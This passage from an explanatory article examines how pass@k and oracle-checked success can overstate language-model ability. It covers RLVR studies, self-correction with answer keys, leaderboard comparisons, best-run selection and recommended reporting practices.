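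The three remaining solutions belong to the problem with the mistaken key. A man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next and then loses 1.5 times his winnings, which is $16.50. His average loss is therefore $3.50, but the key uses $15 for the third loss and gives an average of $3. On this problem, pass@k ranks the 8-billion-parameter model above the 70-billion one because only the smaller model gave the key's wrong answer.

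When a right answer appears only once in thousands of samples, grading it doesn't show whether the model worked it out or got lucky. If one sample in 1,000 hits the answer by luck, lucky hits make up 1% of the successes on a problem with a 10% success rate, but half of them on a problem with a 0.2% success rate. As k grows, more of the gain in pass@k comes from problems with low success rates, where a success is most likely to be luck.

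### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret pass@k in studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each training problem, and a checker marks them. Training then makes the model more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the wrong ones. The model before this training is called the base model.

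Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared pass@k before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. They also tested programming and mathematics with images, usually starting from instruction-tuned models.

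The trained models did better than their base models with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 samples. On AIME 2024, two trained models known for strong results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

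Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
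| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about 5 points, or about 43 problems. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They support this by listing the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the untrained model had not.

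They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base model at every k.

The claim that training narrows the range is too strong for some of the paper's own results. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three were slightly above it and three below. In that comparison, coverage hardly changed while pass@1 more than doubled. Coverage declined clearly only with longer training.

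### Were the base models' extra successes lucky?

Guessing alone could make the base and trained models' pass@k curves cross. Suppose neither model can solve an AIME problem. The base model guesses uniformly among the 1,000 possible answers, while the trained model always gives one of the same three wrong answers. With 1,024 samples, the base model has a 64% chance of giving the correct answer at least once, and the trained model has none. Training would then seem to have removed an ability that the base model never had.

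With 1,024 tries at each AIME 2024 problem, a blind guesser would be expected to hit about 19 of the 30 answers, as many as the trained model solved. The model wasn't simply guessing, since it often got some of these problems right. But the number of problems solved at least once doesn't distinguish the model from a guesser.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for AIME answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it sometimes got right that way. The curves for the remaining 18 problems showed a similar pattern. They then read every solution that reached the right answer on problems with success rates below 5%. The base model had such solutions on seven problems. One case was unclear, and the model had at least one sound solution on five of the other six. The trained model had at least one on four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one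 sound solution on 24 of 25 problems and the trained model on 23 of 25.

Even a person can find it hard to tell whether a solution is sound. Yue and colleagues print two solutions by the base model as examples of correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The solution uses a valid equation, in which the numbers of owners of each item should add up to 2,024 and the amount subtracted from that total should be 905. The model wrote 1,924 and 805. Both figures are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1,119 and the final answer of 73 is correct.

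Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built this distinction into a measure called CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The measure uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right.

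They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO method. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and the contest set AMC23, and absent on Minerva.

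These results suggest that many of the base model's extra successes on AIME came from flawed reasoning. But they rest on one pair of models and on a judge that makes mistakes. If 20 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the judge accepts 5% of flawed solutions, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, and the problem then counts as solved. The judge may also reject sound solutions because they are messy. Base models often write badly formatted text, so this could exaggerate the trained model's lead. To limit both errors, Wen and colleagues compared lenient and strict ways of combining the repeated judgments and checked some judgments by hand.

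They also explain why checking only final answers can improve reasoning. The training method they analyze, GRPO, compares each sample's score with the average for its group. If 20% of a model's samples reason correctly, and correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, the average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Samples with correct reasoning average 0.9 and those with flawed reasoning average 0.1, so on average training makes correct reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely.

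The argument holds only if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, and if groups contain both right and wrong answers. It does not show that training enables the model to solve problems the base model never solves. Training also still rewards individual lucky answers. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered many of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

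### How training can lose a rare solution

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough or on enough kinds of problems. Wen and colleagues report that the 2025 study *ProRL* trained a model for longer and found new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the range of solvable problems can grow or shrink, depending on the subject.

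The falling pass@256 in the table does not refute this reply. At 128 problems per training step, 450 steps would take the model through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Long training on one small set may narrow a model's answers even if equally long training on varied problems does not. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models from much larger training runs would overtake the base model.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a mechanism for the loss. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100 samples and training draws eight samples at a time. All eight are wrong with probability 0.99^8, or 92%. Every sample then has the same score as the group average, so GRPO learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied. The rare correct solution may become too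 improbable to appear before training can reinforce it.

This explanation fits an experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which drawing 32 samples per problem during training, instead of eight, gave a higher pass@128. With 32 samples, the chance of missing a solution that has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample falls from 92% to 72%. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This closed only part of the gap between the two models, as one would expect if some solutions had become extremely improbable.

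Zhou's remedy is to test the base model eight times on each training problem. If it never succeeds, training skips the usual update for that problem and keeps the model close to its original behavior. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, this raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model.

These figures need independent confirmation. Zhou presents every score as a direct measurement, but the pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first ordinary training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though the two papers describe different training schedules. Zhou also reports that ordinary training lost an average of 654 hard problems but only 201 problems overall, which is impossible if both are counts from the same 3,000 problems. The argument about missing samples does not depend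 on these numbers.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same observation, that training cannot reinforce a correct solution the model never samples. A model therefore learns least from standard training on problems just beyond its reach. The paper claims that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can take the model beyond what the base model can do. It tests whether the model can solve problems after training that it could not solve before, given the same large number of samples. A lucky guess could also pass this test unless someone checks the reasoning.

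### Programs and proofs are harder to guess

Luck matters much less when the answer is a program. A program that prints "yes" or "no" at random passes 20 independent tests about once in a million tries, and most programming problems require more complicated output. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the contest problems in CodeContests, and all eight scored zero, even with 10,000 samples per problem. They suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training. If guessing contributed to Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, that would help explain the gap between its two scores, but the lack of code could also explain it.

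Programming results therefore bear on the dispute about training. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on three programming benchmarks, where guessing is an unlikely explanation. But Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the AceReason-Nemotron developers. On a later version of LiveCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks, the trained model kept its lead as k grew. The developers concluded that base models probably rely on guessing in mathematics.

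A sample can still pass through a different kind of luck, because tests are imperfect. Some wrong programs pass, as the previous section described. Tests may also reject correct programs, so a sample must match the expected output as well as solve the problem. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of 122 CodeContests problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of the problems, at least one solution failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the rules in the problem description. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one happens to give the expected output.

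This objection applies least to formal proofs, because the proof is itself the reasoning. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement is right, the reasoning is valid. However, a model may still find a proof without much insight, by trying common commands in many combinations. Some Lean commands carry out routine steps automatically, and one of the example proofs in Brown and colleagues' prompt is only a few lines long and ends with a command that does numerical calculations. One success in 10,000 attempts is enough to prove the theorem, but it is little evidence that the model could prove a similar theorem on its next try.

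### Measures that require more than one success

Lucky guesses count for less when a model must solve a problem more than once. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. At τ = 20%, for example, a problem counts if at least a fifth of the model's samples are correct.

G-Pass@k sets a similar requirement for a fixed number of attempts. It is the chance that at least a chosen fraction of k samples are correct. It equals pass@k when one correct sample is enough, and pass^k when all k must be correct. Pass^k became known through τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

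The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model, Steady, is right 90% of the time on six of ten problems and never on the other four. Another model, Broad, is right 20% of the time on all ten. The last column gives the results of guessing at random among 30 answers.

| Measure | Steady | Broad | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 54% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 67% | 16% |
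| Pass@100 | 60% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Cover@10% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Cover@50% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| G-Pass@10, at least 5 correct | 60% | 3% | nearly 0% |
| Pass^5 | 35% | 0.03% | nearly 0% |

Steady leads on pass@k up to four attempts, and Broad leads from five onward. With 100 attempts, even the guesser beats Steady by 37 points. A Cover@τ threshold of 10% excludes the guesser but not Broad, which succeeds six times as often as a guesser would. A user who can check each answer may prefer Broad, while one who must rely on a single answer would prefer Steady.

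Dragoi and colleagues show exactly how pass@k relates to their measure. If G(τ) is the value of Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the plain average. For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so pass@100 is nearly the same for a model that solves a problem 20% of the time as for one that solves it 90% of the time. Using the weight kτ^(k−1) instead gives pass^k. For pass^5, half of the weight falls on thresholds above 87%.

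Rankings of real models can change in the same way. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms on five kinds of OMEGA problems, then tested it on problems that differed from those in training. Two of the algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, gave nearly the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). GRPO led 22.7% to 20.3% on Cover@20%, but GSPO led 15.4% to 12.0% on Cover@80%. The original model scored 14.9% and 1.1% on these two measures, below both trained versions.

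In a harder test on the probability problems, the original model had the highest pass@k with many samples, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply when the threshold rose to 2.5%. Someone guessing blindly among 30 answers would succeed 3.3% of the time, so much of the original model's lead came from problems on which it succeeded less often than such a guesser.

The threshold should therefore be well above the success rate from guessing, which depends on the task. On questions with four options, a 20% threshold would not exclude a blind guesser. Estimating Cover@τ also takes many samples per problem. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a problem has a 26% chance of getting at least two of ten samples right and so appearing to meet a 20% threshold. Like pass@k, Cover@τ does not check the reasoning, though a researcher could count only solutions with sound reasoning.

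In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing pass@k with an estimate of average accuracy and its uncertainty. Their Bayesian method starts with an assumption about each problem's success rate and updates it with the results. The simplest version treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first. After c correct answers in N samples, the estimated success rate for a problem is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the model's score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

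In the four-problem example from the first section, the model got 9, 4, 2 and 0 of its ten samples right. The four estimates are 10/12, 5/12, 3/12 and 1/12, which average 39.6%, compared with an ordinary pass@1 of 37.5%. The standard deviation is 5.6 points, so a second model that scored 43% on the same problems would not be clearly better. This uncertainty covers only the model's success rates on these four problems, not how it would do on others.

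When models have the same number of samples, this version always ranks them in the same order as average accuracy does. Its benefit is that it also measures uncertainty, which shows when a ranking is premature. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. The better model ranked first 84% of the time with 80 samples per problem, and reaching 95% took about 200 samples per problem.

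Hariri and colleagues also compared how quickly different measures settle on a ranking of 11 real models. On the 2025 HMMT contest, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44 samples per problem on average, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70. The comparison favors the Bayesian method because they treated the ranking by average accuracy over 80 samples as correct. Pass@k with a large k can rank models differently from average accuracy no matter how many samples an evaluator draws, as it does with Steady and Broad.

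## How does oracle-checked success come to be reported as capability?

A paper can present oracle-checked success as a system's own ability without using the term pass@k. This happens when researchers use the answer key to make a choice that the system would have to make for itself in use, such as when to stop revising an answer or which run to count. A related error is to compare one system's many attempts with another's single attempt, even if neither system has seen the key. The researchers often have a reasonable defence, and some of the numbers are good measures of something else.

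### Stopping when the answer is right

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems and answers again. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues, for example, reported improvements of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that these self-correction methods had the model keep trying until its answer matched the correct one. They ran the procedure on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with up to two rounds of correction, then repeated it without access to the correct answers.

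| Model and benchmark | First answer | Corrected, stopping when right | Corrected twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose when the answer key was used and fell when it wasn't. Some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since HotpotQA had only 100 questions and GPT-4 answered only 200 on each of the other two benchmarks.

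When the answer key is used to stop the loop at a correct answer, the score cannot fall, because only wrong answers are retried, up to two more times. The scores in the middle column are therefore a kind of pass@3, except that each new attempt depends on the earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues also calculated what blind guessing would achieve under the same rule. When the model's first answer to a CommonSenseQA question is wrong, four options remain. A random guess among them is right a quarter of the time, and if it fails, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. For GPT-4, guessing would raise the score from 82.0% to 91.0%, above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers. After four rounds, guessing would bring both models to 100%.

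The key helps mostly by protecting right answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that separates this from the model's skill at fixing errors. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ah

Suppose that a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (r) and spoils 4% of its right ones (h). A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 13 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 0.6 points because it has many more right answers to spoil. Stopping at the correct answer makes h zero, and the same models would appear to gain 15 and 3 points.

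The answer key has good uses in such experiments. Huang and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for a perfect checker in tasks where one exists, such as programming with suitable tests, and in cases where the answer is known and someone wants to see the reasoning. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) uses correct labels so that a model can analyze patterns in its own reasoning failures. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the labels to set an upper bound, on the grounds that a model that fails to improve with them will also fail without them. That argument doesn't extend to models that improve with the labels, because they may still get worse without them, as GPT-3.5 did.

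Readers cannot account for the use of an answer key if they do not know about it. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections. They list Reflexion among the methods that used labels to stop once an answer was correct. In Reflexion, a model writes notes on its failures before trying again. A year later, a survey table by Stroebl and colleagues lists Reflexion's checkers as unit tests and a model acting as judge, with no mention of labels. Reflexion covers several kinds of task, so both descriptions may be right for different experiments.

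### Do newer models correct themselves without the key?

Later studies found more mixed results than Huang and colleagues' title implies. Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers once without outside information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference).

Some gains were large, but the largest on GSM8K is hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. The starting score is surprisingly low, since Brown and colleagues found that the older Llama-3-8B solved most of the GSM8K problems they tested in at least three quarters of its attempts at each. Revision may have repaired answers that were cut short or badly formatted, in which case the gain would be little evidence that the model can find errors in its reasoning.

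*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on a mathematics benchmark with four options per question. Unaided revision changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.5 points. Revision also brought no reliable improvement in tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. To see whether the models were fixing their errors or guessing again, the researchers compared the share of wrong answers each model fixed with 33.3%, the share it would fix by picking at random from the other three options. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, no better than guessing, and Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large fixed only about 17%.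 All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers once told which were right, and this accounted for much of the weaker models' gain.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered accuracy on average, but a neutral prompt lowered it least. Tao and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may encourage changes. When they used a more neutral prompt on a different task, rating film reviews, the models revised less often and lost less accuracy.

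*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from adding correction steps to reasoning models, and suggests that these models already check their work while writing the first answer. These results do not rule out self-correction in general, because the experiments prompt existing models to revise, while other researchers train models specifically to check and correct their answers.

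In a coding agent, a failing test can provide the outside information that these models lacked. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment that supplies feedback the deployed system would not receive measures "correction under privileged supervision, not the deployed retry policy". Hidden tests may still set the final score, but their error messages should not reach the agent between attempts unless users would have an equivalent source of feedback.

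### Several attempts against one

A comparison can also mislead when no one uses the answer key to select an answer. If an agent tries a problem five times and its rival tries once, the difference between their scores reflects both the agent's design and its extra attempts.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three published agents on the HumanEval programming problems and compared them with two very simple methods. The agents debug their programs, reflect on failures or search through alternative solutions. "Retry" asks GPT-4 for a program up to five times and stops at the first one that passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 across attempts. Retrying can help even at temperature zero, because repeated calls to a model can still give different answers.

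| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB (debugging) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (reflection) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (search) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Each figure is the mean of five runs. LDB's debugging seems to add 3.7 points over one attempt by GPT-4, but only 0.1 over warming, which is far less than the variation between runs. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern with older versions of the models, and they knew of no agent paper that had compared its method with these simple methods on HumanEval.

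Retry and warming use only the example tests in the problem description, and separate tests determine the score. They are therefore not oracle methods, and a user who supplies such examples could get the same benefit. But it would be a mistake to credit debugging or reflection with a gain that comes from trying again.

The agents' designers could reply that HumanEval is too easy to show the value of planning and debugging, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that these techniques may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Scoring a complete system, including its retries, is also reasonable because that is what a customer buys. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between buyers, who want to know how much accuracy a system gives for its price, and researchers, who want to know which part of the system produced the improvement. An unequal comparison can serve buyers if it includes the costs, but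 it cannot answer the researchers' question.

Huang and colleagues found that multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Comparing debate with a single response would not have shown this, because voting alone often improves on one response.

Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite combines both errors because one side had 250 attempts, with hidden tests to choose among them, and the other had only one.

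### What the SWE-bench leaderboard compares

According to SWE-bench, the top entries on its leaderboard range from simple agent loops to systems that produce several runs and review them, and all are valid ways to fix software issues. A system that generates eight patches and submits one can therefore appear near a system that writes a single patch. This is a fair way to compare complete systems, provided that none uses the hidden tests to choose its patch, but a poor way to compare the underlying models.

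The maintainers therefore created a second leaderboard, Bash Only, for comparing models. Every model on it uses the same minimal agent, which can only type commands. According to SWE-bench, the maintainers do not tune this agent for higher scores. Bash Only scores should usually be lower than those from elaborate systems with the same model, but differences between Bash Only scores depend much more on the models.

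Submitters partly determine how much information the main leaderboard gives about each entry. A list of entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) includes "Skywork-SWE-32B" and, separately, "Skywork-SWE-32B+TTS_Bo8". The suffix stands for test-time scaling with the best of eight. Readers can compare the two entries to see what the extra attempts add, but they can't tell from the name how the system chooses the best of the eight.

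Other entries are harder to interpret. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) notes that submitters do not have to explain in detail how they obtained their results. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of the 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard as of July 30, 2026, had a single usable model tag. Some tags used different names for the same model, and others gave a web address instead of a name. Readers who cannot tell which model an entry used will also find it difficult to find a single-attempt score to compare it with.

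### Solved once, by anything

Some counts combine the successes of different runs, settings or models. Epoch AI has published combined counts for FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in which a problem counts as solved if any included run solved it. Such a count is a pass@k in which the k attempts come from different systems with different budgets.

A combined count can be much higher than the score of any system in it. Suppose five models each solve 40 of 100 problems. All five solve the same 30, and each solves another ten that no other model does. The combined count is 80, but any single model a user picks will solve only 40. To get 80, the user would need to run all five and recognize the right answer each time, or know in advance which model to use for each problem.

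The difference is especially clear for unsolved problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget and five across all attempts. If all five solutions are correct, five is the right number of discoveries to report, because failed attempts don't invalidate a correct proof.

Five successes on 68 problems, or 7%, is a poor estimate of what the next run will achieve. A new run on 68 similar problems, with the same fixed budget, would be expected to solve about two, or 3%. Even that estimate is rough, because if the 68 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, two successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 10%. The 7% isn't a rate for any particular amount of work unless the report also gives the number and size of the attempts behind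 it.

A combined count is also unsuitable for tracking progress. It never falls, so it can't show that a new model is worse than an old one, and it rises as more people try. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving a problem, ten attempts will solve it about 10% of the time and 200 attempts about 87% of the time. A popular model will therefore tend to collect more solutions than an equally good one that few people use.

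For the original FrontierMath problems, a combined count shows how many problems at least one system has solved, which can help a benchmark's designers judge how much room for improvement is left. It does not record discoveries, because Epoch AI already holds the answers. The best estimate of the next run's result is still the average result of past runs with the same model, settings and budget.

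### Choosing the best version on the test set

A team can also use the answer key before the reported run. It might test a benchmark on several versions of a system that differ in prompt, random seed or training checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), then report the version with the highest score. The chosen version may have made only one attempt per problem, so its score looks like an ordinary pass@1.

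Suppose a contest has 30 problems. A model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten, and solves each of the last ten half the time. Its true pass@1 is 50%. A team runs it ten times with different seeds.

| What the team reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten runs | 50% |
| Best of the ten runs | 58% |
| Pass@10 | 67% |

The best run scores eight points above the average only because it was lucky on the uncertain problems. Pass@10 uses the answer key to choose the best attempt at each problem separately. Picking the best run also depends on the key, but it inflates the score less because the same run must be used for all 30 problems. The expected score of the next run is still 50%, whichever seed the team used before.

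Prompts and checkpoints, unlike seeds, can really differ in quality. But the winner's score on the problems used to choose it is still likely to be too high, because the team is more likely to pick a version that was lucky on those problems. The team can avoid this by choosing on one set of problems and measuring on another. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, chose a question-answering system's settings and examples using 100 training questions, then measured its accuracy on 200 others.

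Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-correction. They find it entirely plausible that some prompt would make self-correction raise accuracy on a given benchmark, but they count searching for that prompt as another use of outside feedback. The same effort might also have produced a better prompt for the first answer.

Zhang trained classifiers, or "gates", to decide from a model's first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the first answers scored 80.8%, revising everything scored 72.3% and using the gate scored 86.0%. Zhang discloses that some earlier versions of the training software set the gate's threshold on the same data split that they were given for validation. He could not match every result to its software and settings, so he cannot rule out that the test data influenced those choices. He describes all the gate results as exploratory, and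 the 86.0% is weak evidence that the gate would help on new questions.

Ordinary variation between runs can be large enough for selection to matter. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, twice ran an agent that designs machine-learning systems, using identical settings and seeds. Test accuracy differed by up to 4.8 points on one of six tasks. They chose designs using validation data and used the test data only once, after selection.

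Kapoor and colleagues found signs of inflated scores in published agent evaluations. When they reran agents five times, many of the original scores were higher than all five new scores, and some reported baselines were lower than all five. An original score from another run under the same conditions would beat all five reruns about one time in six. That many did suggests that something else differed. Researchers may have picked a good run to report, but changes in the models or the grading software could have had the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues also found two agents whose evaluations marked some failed tasks as successes.

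Cost is the main defence for reporting a single run. One run of a software agent on the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000 at the time, so few teams could afford five. This explains why error estimates are often missing, but it doesn't justify choosing the best run when a team has several.

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without running many versions. STeP, which topped the leaderboard of the web-browsing benchmark WebArena with 35.8%, used instructions written for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, it reached a user's profile on a copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this design suited STeP's developers, who were studying how to combine instructions for tasks known in advance. However, readers could not rely on the leaderboard score to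 predict how STeP would perform on unfamiliar websites.

Benchmark designers can prevent much of this by keeping some problems secret. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had or planned to have held-out material suited to their purpose. A benchmark for web agents in general, for example, should hold out whole tasks, not only new examples of familiar ones.

### What a report should state

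Developers can report scores on the same benchmark without having tested the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Developers commonly leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers, for example because a test needs internet access. If a model solved 358 of 477 tasks, its score would be 75.1%. On all 500, it would be between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The two scores would probably be close, because these tasks were not left out for being hard, but the difference could be larger than the gap between two leading models.

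Labels for extra attempts need similar care. "Parallel sampling" means only that the system made several attempts at once. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, the selector's score and the oracle's came from the same eight runs, so an announcement could have used this label for either. "Best of eight" is also unclear, because it may mean the attempt that a scoring model rated highest or the one that passed the hidden tests. If the label specifies a majority vote or an internal scoring model, the result is a selected accuracy that a user could obtain by paying for all the attempts. Even then, it should not appear beside a competitor's single-attempt score without a note.

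Seven facts are enough to distinguish most of these cases.

| Fact to report | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Selector | Whether a vote, a scoring model, tests or the answer key chose the final answer |
| Information the selector could see | Whether a user would have the same information at that moment |
| Attempts per problem | Whether the systems had equal chances, counting revisions, discarded runs and runs with other settings |
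| Cost | What a user would pay for all the attempts and for choosing among them |
| Pass@1 | What one attempt achieves, preferably as an average over several runs |
| Selected accuracy | What the user receives |
| Pass@k | The most that any selector could have achieved with the same attempts |

The last three should come from the same attempts on the same problems. Otherwise, the recovered share may partly reflect luck or a difference in temperature. Researchers should also report how many problems they included and which data they used to choose the prompt, settings and checkpoint.

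Reported costs should reflect how people would use the system. Kapoor and colleagues show this with NovelQA, a benchmark that asks many questions about one novel at once. One system reads the whole novel, while another looks up only the relevant passages. On the benchmark, the lookup system costs about half as much as the other, which can read the novel once and answer every question. For users who ask questions one at a time, the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting token counts as well as prices, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

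## When is oracle-checked success the right thing to measure?

Pass@k is the right measure when someone needs to know whether a correct answer is among the samples, even if no system could have picked it out. Developers need to know this when they look for a system's weak part or try to predict what training will achieve. So do people who assess attackers who can try many times, and anyone searching for one valuable answer.

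### Finding what limits a system

Suppose two systems each draw 20 samples per problem and return the right answer on 40% of problems. Pass@20 is 45% for the first system and 90% for the second. A perfect selector would add 5 points to the first system's score, so its developers need a model that writes correct answers more often. It would add 50 points to the second system's score, so its developers should work on the tests, judge or voting rule that chooses the answer.

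Pass@k sets an upper limit on how much better selection could add, but it does not show that anyone can build the better selector. On BigCodeBench, for example, the model's own tests often could not tell right programs from wrong ones. Galanti and colleagues suggest letting the model run its programs and revise its tests over several turns in such cases, but they did not try this. A model can also reach a high pass@k by guessing, in which case there is no real ability for a better selector to recover.

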